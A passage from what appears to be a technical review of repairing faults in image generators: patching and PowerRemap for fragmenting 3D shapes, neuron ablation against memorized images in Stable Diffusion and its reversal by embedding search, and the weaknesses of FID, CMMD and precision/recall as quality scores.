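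Probing was useful here but perhaps not necessary. Slow training is noticeable without it, and several GAN projects, including StyleGAN-XL, had already used pretrained encoders to speed up training. Probing gave Yu and colleagues a reason to align the generator's hidden layers with the encoder's features, but they chose the layer by training with several and comparing FIDs. Layer 8 worked best, although SiT's probe accuracy peaked at layer 20.

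## Failures traced to single components: broken 3D shapes and memorized images

REPA changes how a whole generator trains, but if a failure depends on a small part of the network, such as one layer or a few units, engineers may be able to repair the finished network without retraining it. Researchers have reported such repairs for 3D generators whose shapes break into pieces and for Stable Diffusion, which can reproduce some of its training images almost exactly. Later experiments showed that the Stable Diffusion repair hid the copied images without removing them.

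### Activation patching

Staniszewski and colleagues used activation patching to find the layers that determine which word appears on a sign. The same method can locate a failure if researchers have two similar inputs, one that works and one that fails. They run the network on the good input and store its activations. Then they run it on the bad input from the same starting noise, but replace one layer's output at one denoising step with the stored one. If the failure disappears, correcting that one output is enough to prevent it. They repeat the test for each layer and step.

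A success is more informative when the copied part is small. Copying everything in a late layer would nearly always work, because those activations already contain most of the good run's result.

Researchers can also copy an activation from the bad run into the good one. If the good run then fails in the same way, that activation is enough on its own to cause the failure.

### 3D shapes that break into pieces

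Plattner, Paischer and colleagues (2026), in *Meltdown*, applied patching to WaLa and Make-a-Shape, two diffusion transformers that reconstruct a 3D surface from a sparse set of points measured on it. Moving the points slightly along the surface can break the output into hundreds of pieces, a failure the researchers call meltdown.

The main test object was a sphere with 400 evenly spaced points. The researchers moved each point gradually toward a randomly displaced position and ran most of their tests with the points 40 percent of the way there. By then, a point has moved about 5 percent of the sphere's radius on average, more than a quarter of the typical distance between neighbors. At this setting, WaLa failed from all 100 starting noises, and its output was in 144 pieces on average.

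The failure is visible in the output, and the spacing of the points predicts it well. The researchers measured crowding by adding up 1/distance² over all pairs of points. None of 675 runs failed when this sum was less than 1 percent above its value for evenly spaced points, while 762 of 765 failed when it was more than 20 percent above. Patching was therefore useful mainly for finding where to intervene.

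WaLa has 32 blocks and uses 8 denoising steps. Plattner and colleagues first patched each of the 512 places where the blocks take in information about the points. Only replacing the cross-attention output of block 4 (counting from 0) at the first step repaired the sphere. That output is a table of 1,728 tokens by 1,152 channels, or about two million numbers, though they call it a single activation.

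They then patched 19 places in every block, which took 4,864 patches for each of three starting noises. At the first step, copying the whole residual stream at the input of block 4 or anywhere after it also worked. At later steps, a few patches to MLPs in the first and last blocks produced a connected but less round shape.

Copying the cross-attention output from a bad run into a good one never broke the sphere, at block 4 or anywhere else, so a bad output at block 4 is not enough to cause the failure, although correcting it is enough to prevent it. Plattner and colleagues call the layer a "handle" on the failure and accept that the fault may be spread over several components.

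They say the first step matters because small differences grow during denoising. In 1,000 runs, the half-finished shapes formed one cluster after the first step and two clusters from the second step on, one leading to spheres and the other to fragments. But these runs used the 40 percent setting, at which all 100 unmodified runs in another test failed, so spheres must be rare at that setting.

### From the faulty layer to a repair

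To find out what was wrong with the layer's output, the researchers used singular value decomposition to split the difference between the bad and good versions into patterns ranked by strength. Removing the 5 strongest patterns repaired none of 100 runs, removing 10 repaired 76, and removing 20 repaired all 100.

The controls changed the output by the same total amount in random directions, by adding noise or by shrinking all of it equally. None of the 2,800 control runs produced a sphere. These controls are better than zeroing random channels in Stable Diffusion 3, which disturbed the network far less than zeroing the large channel did.

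The correction requires a good set of points for the same object, which someone with a bad set doesn't have. Plattner and colleagues therefore designed PowerRemap, which splits the output itself into patterns with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest, and changes the strengths to

$$\sigma'_i = \frac{\sigma_i^{\gamma}}{\sigma_1^{\gamma-1}}$$

Suppose the strengths are 10, 9 and 0.1. With γ = 1.05, they become 10, 8.95 and 0.08, so the weak pattern loses a fifth of its strength and the others hardly change. With γ = 100, they become 10, 0.0003 and practically 0.

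Make-a-Shape needed a γ of about 1.05 to 1.1, but WaLa used 100, which removes nearly everything except the strongest pattern and any others almost as strong. Replacing the layer's output with zeros also repaired the sphere in WaLa, but made it worse in Make-a-Shape. The researchers attribute the repair in WaLa to the many other routes by which information about the points reaches the network. Make-a-Shape has fewer such routes. PowerRemap may therefore work in WaLa mostly by switching off much of one layer for one step. Plattner and colleagues don't report how many of their other test shapes zeros would have repaired, so it's unclear whether WaLa needs the more elaborate method.

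### How often PowerRemap works

The researchers tested the repair on scans of household objects and on computer models of jet-engine brackets:

| Model and shapes | Shapes tested | Shapes that broke | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaLa, household objects | 1,030 | 926 | 910 (98.3%) |
| WaLa, brackets | 381 | 352 | 344 (97.7%) |
| Make-a-Shape, household objects | 130 | 130 | 110 (84.6%) |
| Make-a-Shape, brackets | 30 | 30 | 25 (83.3%) |

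A program searched for the smallest displacement that would break each shape, so the third column does not measure the failure rate in normal use. The researchers tested PowerRemap only at that displacement, and larger ones may be harder to repair.

For Make-a-Shape, the researchers tried ten values of γ per shape and counted a success if any of them worked. A fair comparison would be ten new starting noises per shape without PowerRemap. In the sphere test, 25 of 100 unmodified Make-a-Shape runs came out in one piece, so ten attempts would include at least one success about 94 percent of the time. The researchers tested retrying only on WaLa, where all 24 attempts failed.

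They also tried spacing the sphere's points more evenly before giving them to WaLa, which didn't help. But their method reduced the unevenness by only about a fifth, so one that reduces it more might still work.

The evidence on quality is limited. For the household objects and brackets, any shape in one piece counted as repaired, so a featureless lump would have passed. The researchers measured accuracy only for spheres, using chamfer distance, which measures how far points on the generated surface are from the nearest points on the correct one. The distance was 0.0887 after the repair, 0.0917 for good inputs and 0.1122 for broken shapes. They tested whether PowerRemap harms intact shapes on one bracket, which stayed in one piece in every run.

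Other faults in 3D generators may be fixable without tracing them to a component. In *Symmetry Matters*, Caytuiro and Sipiran discuss the meltdown study but do no patching. They found that several generators made airplanes, cars and chairs that were less symmetrical than those in the training data. They retrained generators on half-objects and mirrored the outputs, which makes the finished shape symmetrical whatever the network has learned.

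### Switching off neurons to stop copying

Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces some of its training images almost exactly when given certain captions, which can expose private or copyrighted pictures. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) used 500 captions known to cause this copying to look for the neurons that trigger it. Some captions make the model copy a whole image, while others make it copy only a template, such as the layout of a phone-case advertisement.

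A neuron here is one output channel of a cross-attention value layer, which brings information from the prompt into the image computation. Hintersdorf and colleagues searched seven of these layers. Their method, NeMo, uses ablation instead of patching:

1. Compare the first denoising step from ten starting noises. For an ordinary caption the results vary, but for a memorized one they are very similar.
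2. For each neuron, calculate how unusual its activation a is for this caption, z = (a − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over ordinary captions. Switch off every neuron with a z above 5 or below −5. If the first steps are still too similar, lower the limit and add the most active neurons in each layer until they are not.
3. Switch neurons back on, first a layer at a time and then individually, and keep off only those that the reduction in similarity depends on.

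For a neuron with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, an activation of 5 gives a z of 6, so step 2 would switch it off.

The final sets had a median of 4 neurons for whole-image copies and 21 for templates. For 28 captions, a single neuron was enough. For whole-image copies, switching off the chosen neurons lowered the median similarity between the generated and original images from 0.83 to 0.09, where 1 is a perfect match. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 0.80. The match between image and caption hardly changed, and FID on ordinary prompts stayed about the same with up to 750 neurons off.

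This is good evidence that the neurons matter for these captions. Hintersdorf and colleagues go further and say that single neurons are often responsible for memorizing an image. But they also write that the neurons trigger copying that other parts of the network carry out. If the neurons are only a trigger, turning them off leaves the image in the network, and a different input might still produce it.

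### Bringing the images back

Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Finding DoRI*, a reply to NeMo. Several of them had also worked on NeMo.

They searched for inputs that would make the repaired network copy the image again. Instead of trying new captions, they adjusted the text embedding y, the list of vectors that the text encoder makes from a caption, by repeating

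$$y \leftarrow y - \eta\, \nabla_y \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y) \rVert^2$$

Here x_t is the memorized image with noise ε added, t is the noise level and ε_θ is the network's prediction of that noise. Each step changes y so that the network recovers this image better, while the network's weights stay fixed. The size of the change depends on η.

The researchers ran 50 steps per image and counted an image as copied if at least one of ten attempts had a similarity above 0.7. They also tested Wanda, a method that sets individual weights to zero instead of switching off neurons.

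| Network | Images copied with the original caption | Images copied with the adjusted embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired with NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Repaired with Wanda | 0% | 72% |

The 20 percent is already higher than one would expect from NeMo's median similarity, because a median can look good even when a minority of images are still reproduced. With NeMo, a single adjustment step brought back 73 percent of the images.

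A long enough search can make Stable Diffusion produce almost any picture, so the result needed a control. Kowalczuk and colleagues ran the same 50-step search on images that the network had not memorized, and at most 2 percent came out as copies. Reproducing such images reliably took more than 500 steps. The network evidently still contained the information needed for the memorized images.

NeMo still offers some protection when people use Stable Diffusion through a website, because they normally can't enter an embedding directly. It offers much less once the weights are public, or if the developer has promised to delete an image.

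### Does a memorized image have a location?

Kowalczuk and colleagues also claim that memorization isn't local. They started 100 searches for one memorized image from random embeddings, and all succeeded. The embeddings that triggered the image were farther apart than the starting points, so they don't lie close to the original caption.

Activations for these 100 embeddings differed about as much as those for 100 captions of different memorized images. The weights selected by NeMo and Wanda also varied with the embedding. Wanda's selections overlapped by less than 60 percent in most layers. NeMo's overlapped by more than 80 percent in all but the first layer, but that figure is misleading because layers where it selected nothing counted as perfect agreement.

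These results show that NeMo and Wanda don't find one fixed set of weights for each image, but they are weaker evidence that no such set exists. A value layer multiplies the embedding by a matrix, so very different embeddings will usually produce very different activations there, wherever the network stores the image. The activations also differed throughout the rest of the network, which is stronger evidence. But the comparison of weights covered only the layers where NeMo and Wanda operate, and Kowalczuk and colleagues acknowledge that memorization could be localized in other parts of the network.

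"Local" can also describe memorization in which the generator copies only part of a training image. In *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) use the word this way and find that existing detection methods do much worse on these images. A low similarity score for a whole image therefore doesn't rule out a copied face or logo.

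### Retraining against many triggers

Kowalczuk and colleagues propose fine-tuning the whole network instead of switching parts of it off. They first use a repaired network to make substitutes that resemble each memorized image in subject and style but don't copy it. During training, they keep searching for embeddings that bring back the original, and they train the network to respond to each embedding with a substitute. They also train it on ordinary captioned images to preserve its other abilities.

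After five passes through the data, adjusted embeddings brought back only 2 percent of the images. There was no sign of general damage. FID improved slightly, from 14.44 to 13.61, though the additional training on ordinary images may explain this. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, adjusted embeddings brought back 6 percent of the images after fine-tuning, compared with all of them after NeMo and 53 percent after Wanda.

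Fine-tuning with LoRA didn't work. This fits the claim that the images are spread through the network, but LoRA's small added matrices may have been too limited. The full method takes more compute than switching off neurons, and it requires developers to know which images the network has memorized. As with the people missing from GAN images, a failed search doesn't prove that no suitable input exists.

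*Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (May 2026), as its title indicates, links memorization to the output of the text encoder. This could help explain why certain captions trigger copying, but the content of the copied image must still come from the denoising network, since random embeddings can also produce it. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*, from the same month, tries to reduce memorization through the model's weights. It also cites earlier evidence that memorization during LoRA fine-tuning grows with the size of the added matrices.

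### Searching again after the repair

The three repairs differ most in how hard researchers tried to make the failure return:

| | PowerRemap | NeMo | Fine-tuning against many triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs in the main test | One set of displaced points per shape | One caption per image | Adjusted embeddings for each image |
| New search after the repair | Not reported | Brought back 99% of images | Brought back 2% of images |
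| Check on ordinary output | One bracket, still in one piece | FID almost unchanged | FID slightly better |

PowerRemap repaired more than 1,200 shapes in WaLa, but the program had found every failure by searching the unmodified network. Other displacements might break the same shapes with PowerRemap on. Plattner and colleagues could test this by rerunning the program on each shape with PowerRemap on, then comparing the number of failures and the size of the displacements that cause them with the original results.

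## What the standard quality scores register and what they miss

Most of the repair studies use FID to show either that a repair improved the images or that it didn't make them worse overall. But two StyleGAN generators with equal FIDs produced visibly different images of cats, and FID got worse midway through the redesign that led to StyleGAN3. Several groups have therefore tested the scores themselves.

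### Asking people whether an image is real

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, compared FID and 16 other scores with human judgment. They generated 100,000 images with each of 41 models, including GANs and diffusion models. Each model was trained on one of four datasets: ImageNet, faces, LSUN bedrooms or CIFAR10, a set of very small pictures. More than 1,000 paid participants looked at generated images and training photographs one at a time and judged whether each was real, giving 207,000 answers in total. The human error rate is the share of wrong answers, so a higher rate means a model's images are more convincing.

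Images from diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the four datasets and tied with those from GANs and transformers on faces, but FID often ranked GANs higher. Outside CIFAR10, no common score computed with Inception-v3 correlated strongly with how often people were fooled. The threshold for a strong correlation was 0.5, which leaves three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

FID also rewards variety, which nobody can judge from one image, so some disagreement between FID and human judgments would be legitimate. Stein and colleagues therefore measured the variety within each ImageNet class. GigaGAN, a large GAN, matched the variety of the training photographs less closely than most of the diffusion models did, yet it had a better FID. People also did not mistake unusual photographs for fakes, an error that would have counted against models with more variety.

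Replacing Inception-v3 with DINOv2 largely removed the disagreement between the scores and the participants' judgments. The researchers chose DINOv2 from nine encoders partly because its scores matched those judgments for these 41 models, so the match may be weaker for new generators.

Most of the repairs are judged by comparing versions of the same generator, so a bias in FID between GANs and diffusion models matters less for them. It matters more when comparing EDM2, a diffusion model, with StyleGAN-XL, a GAN. If FID favors GANs, it probably understates EDM2's lead.

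### What FID responds to in a picture

In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) used Grad-CAM to inspect FID itself. They calculated the statistics for 49,999 generated images, added one more, and located the parts of the added image that affected FID most. In portraits, these parts were usually outside the face, on things such as seat belts and bow ties. Inception-v3 was trained to sort photographs into 1,000 ImageNet classes, none of which is "person" or "face". ImageNet does have several cat classes, and in pictures of cats FID depended more on the animal.

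This suggested that a generator could improve its FID by matching the mix of ImageNet classes, without drawing better faces. To test this without changing the generator, the researchers produced 250,000 images with StyleGAN2 and weighted each one to minimize the FID of the weighted collection. They then drew 50,000 of the images, using the weights as probabilities. As a check, they calculated the Fréchet distance with features from CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions.

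| Images | FID, random sample | FID, chosen sample | Change in FID | Change in CLIP distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% | −4% |
| Cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | −63% | −11% |
| Cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | −63% | −5% |
| Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −72% | −11% |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | −42% | −5% |

The chosen images looked no better, though a real improvement of 60 percent would be obvious. The 10 percent of images with the largest weights had about as many artifacts as the 10 percent with the smallest. The small drop in the CLIP distance is consistent with a slight improvement, perhaps because the chosen sample had a more realistic mix of accessories and backgrounds.

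Selecting which images to include changed FID by a factor of three here. The scores for the GAN Dissection repair also came from a selected collection, so this result adds to the doubts about them.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID useful. A very high value reliably indicates that training has failed, and FID is good for tracking progress during a training run. When tuning settings improves FID, the images generally look better too, though this is based more on experience than on experiments. They advise caution when using FID to compare generators that differ substantially in architecture or training method. Many of the repairs fall between these cases because they change a single generator step by step, but sometimes by a great deal.

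### Training toward the score

FID is more likely to mislead when training uses a network similar to the one that computes FID. Projected FastGAN, for example, is a GAN whose discriminator uses an encoder trained on ImageNet classes. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared it with StyleGAN2 on faces, at about the same FID and recall. Projected FastGAN's faces had many more distortions, and its CLIP distance was much worse. This is probably because the discriminator passes on information about ImageNet classes, which the generator then reproduces. Such encoders may still be useful for training, but FID is a less trustworthy measure of their benefit.

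The researchers give the same warning about StyleGAN-XL, which is another reason to think EDM2's lead over it may be larger than the scores indicate. Similarly, a Fréchet distance based on DINOv2 would be a poor measure of a generator trained with REPA, because the training targets the same features. A distance based on CLIP would be more independent.

In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained generators directly on the Fréchet distance. This had seemed impractical because a reliable FID needs tens of thousands of images, far more than a network can learn from in one training step. Their method keeps the features of recent images in memory. At each step, the generator makes about a thousand new images, and the program uses the whole stored set to compute the distance but only the new images to adjust the generator. A second version stores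 running averages of the feature statistics instead of the features themselves.

A generator that makes each picture in one step reached an FID of 0.72. The table compares this with other results on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. W-Flow comes from *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026), and FiST from *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026).

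| Images | FID |
|---|---|
| Real photographs from the validation set | 1.68 |
| REPA | 1.42 |
| W-Flow, one step | 1.29 |
| Generator working on DINOv2 features (Zheng and colleagues) | 1.13 |
| FiST, a few steps | 1.11 |
| One-step generator trained on FID | 0.72 |

All five generators score better on FID than real validation photographs, yet Yang and colleagues point out that people can still easily tell generated images from real ones. Generators can outscore real photographs because FID measures distance to the training photographs, which the generators were trained to fit, while the validation photographs are a separate sample. Once a generator scores below the validation photographs' 1.68, a further drop is poor evidence that its images have become more realistic.

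Some researchers now seem to treat scores from models trained directly on FID as a separate category. The full title of the FiST paper ends with "without Fréchet Losses". W-Flow's claim to the one-step record, made a month after the 0.72 result, presumably excludes such models.

Training on a Fréchet distance can improve a generator's images, not just exploit the score. Yang and colleagues took generators that normally need many steps and made them generate images in one, which initially gave an FID of around 300. Training with the new loss turned them into usable one-step generators. When newer encoders replaced Inception-v3 in the loss, the images looked better but FID was worse than after training on FID itself. The choice of encoder therefore affects which improvements the training makes.

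FID can also rank models differently from other scores that use the same encoder. *Advanced Pixel Diffusion Model with Guided Sparse Global Refinement* (2026) reports an FID of 1.60 on ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels, slightly better than a rival model's 1.69. But the rival has the better Inception Score, 332.6 to 317.9. The Inception Score measures how confident and varied the classifier's predictions are, without using the real images.

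### Replacing the encoder or the distance

FID has a second weakness besides its encoder, because the Fréchet formula treats each collection of features as Gaussian and uses only its mean and covariance. Suppose half of a collection's points are at −1 and half at 1. Their mean is 0 and their variance is 1, the same as for a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The formula therefore gives a distance of 0 between the two, although most of the bell curve's points lie between −1 and 1, where the other collection has none.

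In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) moved four clusters of points further and further apart while keeping the overall mean and covariance fixed. The Fréchet distance stayed at zero because it compares only means and covariances. They also ran three statistical tests on the Inception features of 30,000 photographs, and all three rejected FID's assumption that such features are Gaussian.

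Their replacement, CMMD, combines CLIP features with a distance called maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)], \qquad k(a,b) = e^{-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Here x and x′ are the features of two real images, and y and y′ are those of two generated ones. The similarity k is 1 for identical features and falls toward 0 as they become more different. If the average similarity is 0.990 between real images, 0.992 between generated images and 0.9906 between a real and a generated image, the result is 0.0008, which CMMD multiplies by 1,000 to give 0.8. A lower score is better. The formula makes no assumption about how either set of features is distributed.

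The main test used Muse, a text-to-image model that refines its pictures in repeated passes. Jayasumana and colleagues compared the full model, which makes 24 passes at low resolution and 8 at high resolution, to a weakened version that stopped after 20 low-resolution and 3 high-resolution passes. Both versions generated images for the same 1,633 prompts using the same random seeds, and three raters judged each pair of images.

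| | Full model | Weakened model |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' preference | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| KID | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 |

FID clearly ranked the wrong model higher, and so did KID, which applies another version of maximum mean discrepancy to Inception features. KID's failure suggests that the encoder is the problem, since changing only the distance didn't help. Stein and colleagues similarly found that several distances ranked models almost identically when the encoder was the same. A row in the Muse table for Fréchet distance with CLIP features would have been useful. If that distance had also ranked the full model higher, the Gaussian assumption would look like a minor problem in practice.

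Comparing one model with a deliberately weakened copy is enough to show that FID can be badly wrong, but not that CMMD is right in general. Stein and colleagues found that CLIP focuses on a picture's few main objects, perhaps because the captions it learns from seldom describe texture. A score based on CLIP, such as CMMD, might therefore miss the loss of fine detail that Gan and colleagues caused by zeroing one channel in Stable Diffusion 3. *APEX* (2026) notes criticism that maximum mean discrepancy depends too much on the choice of kernel, although Jayasumana and colleagues say that changing the kernel's bandwidth didn't alter the overall trends. *M3-Score* (2026) objects to using CLIP for medical images because it was trained on ordinary pictures.

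Yang and colleagues use six encoders instead of looking for a single best one. For each encoder φ, they divide the distance between the generated images G and the training photographs T by the distance between the validation photographs V and T:

$$\mathrm{FDr}_\phi = \frac{\mathrm{FD}_\phi(G,T)}{\mathrm{FD}_\phi(V,T)}$$

Real validation photographs have a ratio of 1 by definition. With Inception-v3 alone, dividing the record FID of 0.72 by the real photographs' 1.68 gives 0.43, which would put the generated images closer to the training set than real photographs are. Averaged over six encoders, the best ratio was 1.89, so generated images were still almost twice as far from the training set as real photographs. A generator is less likely to score well by accident on six encoders than on one, but developers could train on these too.

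*CADMA* (2026) describes FID as still the dominant benchmark for image generation, despite the alternatives. It also points out that CMMD, like FID, combines realism and variety into one number.

### Nine digits that recall didn't miss

Precision and recall are supposed to measure fidelity and variety separately, but recall can miss a severe loss of variety. Alaa and colleagues showed this with images of handwritten digits. They used a GAN to generate 1,000 images of each digit from 0 to 9, then deleted each image of the digits 1 to 9 with a set probability and replaced the deleted images with new zeros. At a probability of 0.9, the collection has about 9,100 zeros and about 100 of each other digit.

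FID rose steadily as digits disappeared. Precision and recall didn't change until the probability reached 1 and only zeros were left. Both measures check whether each image falls within the range of the other collection, but not how common such images are, so a few generated sevens are enough for the real sevens to count as covered.

Alaa and colleagues cite an earlier definition of precision and recall, but the version with spheres should have the same weakness. When most of the generated sevens disappear, those that remain are farther from their neighbors, so their spheres grow and still cover many of the real sevens.

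To detect the loss, Alaa and colleagues take the most typical fraction β of the generated images and measure how many real images it covers, repeating this for every β from 0 to 1. If most of the generated images show the digit zero, the typical ones show little else, and coverage falls. This measure declined as digits disappeared, while the matching measure of realism correctly stayed the same.

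Recall may not register the shortage of people in GAN images. A generator that drew people a tenth as often as it should might lose almost no recall, but Bau and colleagues' counts of object classes would reveal the shortage. Precision is also an unreliable guide to how convincing images look. Stein and colleagues found that people didn't consistently find the images from high-precision generators more convincing, even when precision was measured with encoders whose Fréchet distance agreed well with human judgment. This makes StyleGAN2's small loss of precision and gain in recall harder to interpret.

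None of these measures detects copying, which matters for repairs such as NeMo. Alaa and colleagues proposed an authenticity score, which counts a generated image as copied if the image is closer to its nearest training image than any other training image is. Stein and colleagues recalculated the score with a test set that the generators couldn't have memorized because they weren't trained on it. The results were nearly the same, so the score must mainly reflect something other than copying, probably realism. Stein and colleagues recommend searching for copies directly, although this takes more work.

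### Prompts and preferences

FID and CMMD also don't account for which prompt produced which image. If equal numbers of prompts asked for cats and dogs, a text-to-image model could draw a perfect dog for every cat prompt and a perfect cat for every dog prompt without changing either score. Researchers use other scores to test whether a model follows its prompts.

*Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025) uses two common quality scores, CLIP Score and ImageReward. CLIP Score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's features for the image and the prompt. ImageReward comes from a model trained on human feedback to predict which images people prefer, and it agrees with human rankings better than FID or CLIP Score does. More specialized tests, such as CVTG-2K for written text, check a single ability.

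A fault may show up in only one kind of score, as the loss of detail in Stable Diffusion 3 did. Automatic scores can also conflict with human ratings, as they did on how well Turri and colleagues' method followed prompts. Researchers still use human ratings as the standard for checking automatic scores, but collecting human ratings after every training run costs too much.

### What scores and inspection each provide

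A program can score any number of generators in the same way, so scores are easy to produce and repeat. Comparisons between scores from different papers are less certain. *TRIG* (2026) cites evidence that resizing or compressing images changes their FID, and that the error in FID estimates varies between models.

A score doesn't identify the cause of a flaw. StyleGAN's FID didn't reveal the spikes in its feature maps, but researchers who inspected the maps traced the spikes to the normalization step.

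Inspection relies on human judgment, such as deciding which generated bedrooms have noticeable artifacts. It also doesn't rank generators, and Bau and colleagues didn't offer GAN Dissection as a replacement for FID.

Researchers can also use each approach to check the other. Bau and colleagues used FID to find suspicious units, and Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used heatmaps to find out why FID was unreliable.

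### Could interpretation be a form of evaluation?

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) want inspecting a network to do more than explain bad scores. They argue that two networks can produce equally good outputs even if one uses a sound method and the other uses a shortcut that will fail on unfamiliar inputs. Testing the outputs may not reveal this difference, but understanding how each network works would.

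For this to work, claims about a mechanism must be falsifiable by an intervention. They must also be reproducible, so that repeated analyses find the same mechanism, even on somewhat different inputs, and they must let researchers predict how the network will behave in untested cases.

The main example is a translation program that turns "the doctor" into the masculine Spanish *el doctor*. Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, and one neuron triggers the masculine form. The neuron might respond to the profession, which would be a bias, or to the person's sex, which would not. Both explanations fit all the training data. Only inputs that separate the two, such as a sentence about a female doctor, can show which is right.

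Lee and colleagues also explain why interventions often fail to repair a network. Changing a feature may affect several behaviors, and the same change may work on one input but not on a similar one. Several features may also influence the same behavior, with no clear way to tell which is the cause. In one case they cite, sparse autoencoders trained on chat conversations found a feature for refusing requests, but it didn't carry over to ordinary web text.

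Their examples come mostly from language models, but the same problems have occurred in repairs of image generators. For example, Tousi and colleagues' correction removed people's glasses along with the defects.

Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
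| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models must base their output on concepts that experts defined beforehand. In one of the paper's success stories, experts' corrections improved one that assessed arthritis from knee X-rays.

No family meets all three standards. The ratings are the researchers' own judgments, without a stated scoring rule, and the paper presents an argument rather than an experiment. The table also has no row for ablation or activation patching, which supply much of the causal evidence about image generators.

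The standards are practical, and researchers have already tested some claims about image generators this way. The claim that switching off a few neurons removes a memorized image was falsifiable, and Kowalczuk and colleagues disproved it. Zheng and colleagues' explanation of why narrow transformers can't learn to generate DINOv2 features was predictive, since their formula gave errors close to those they measured.
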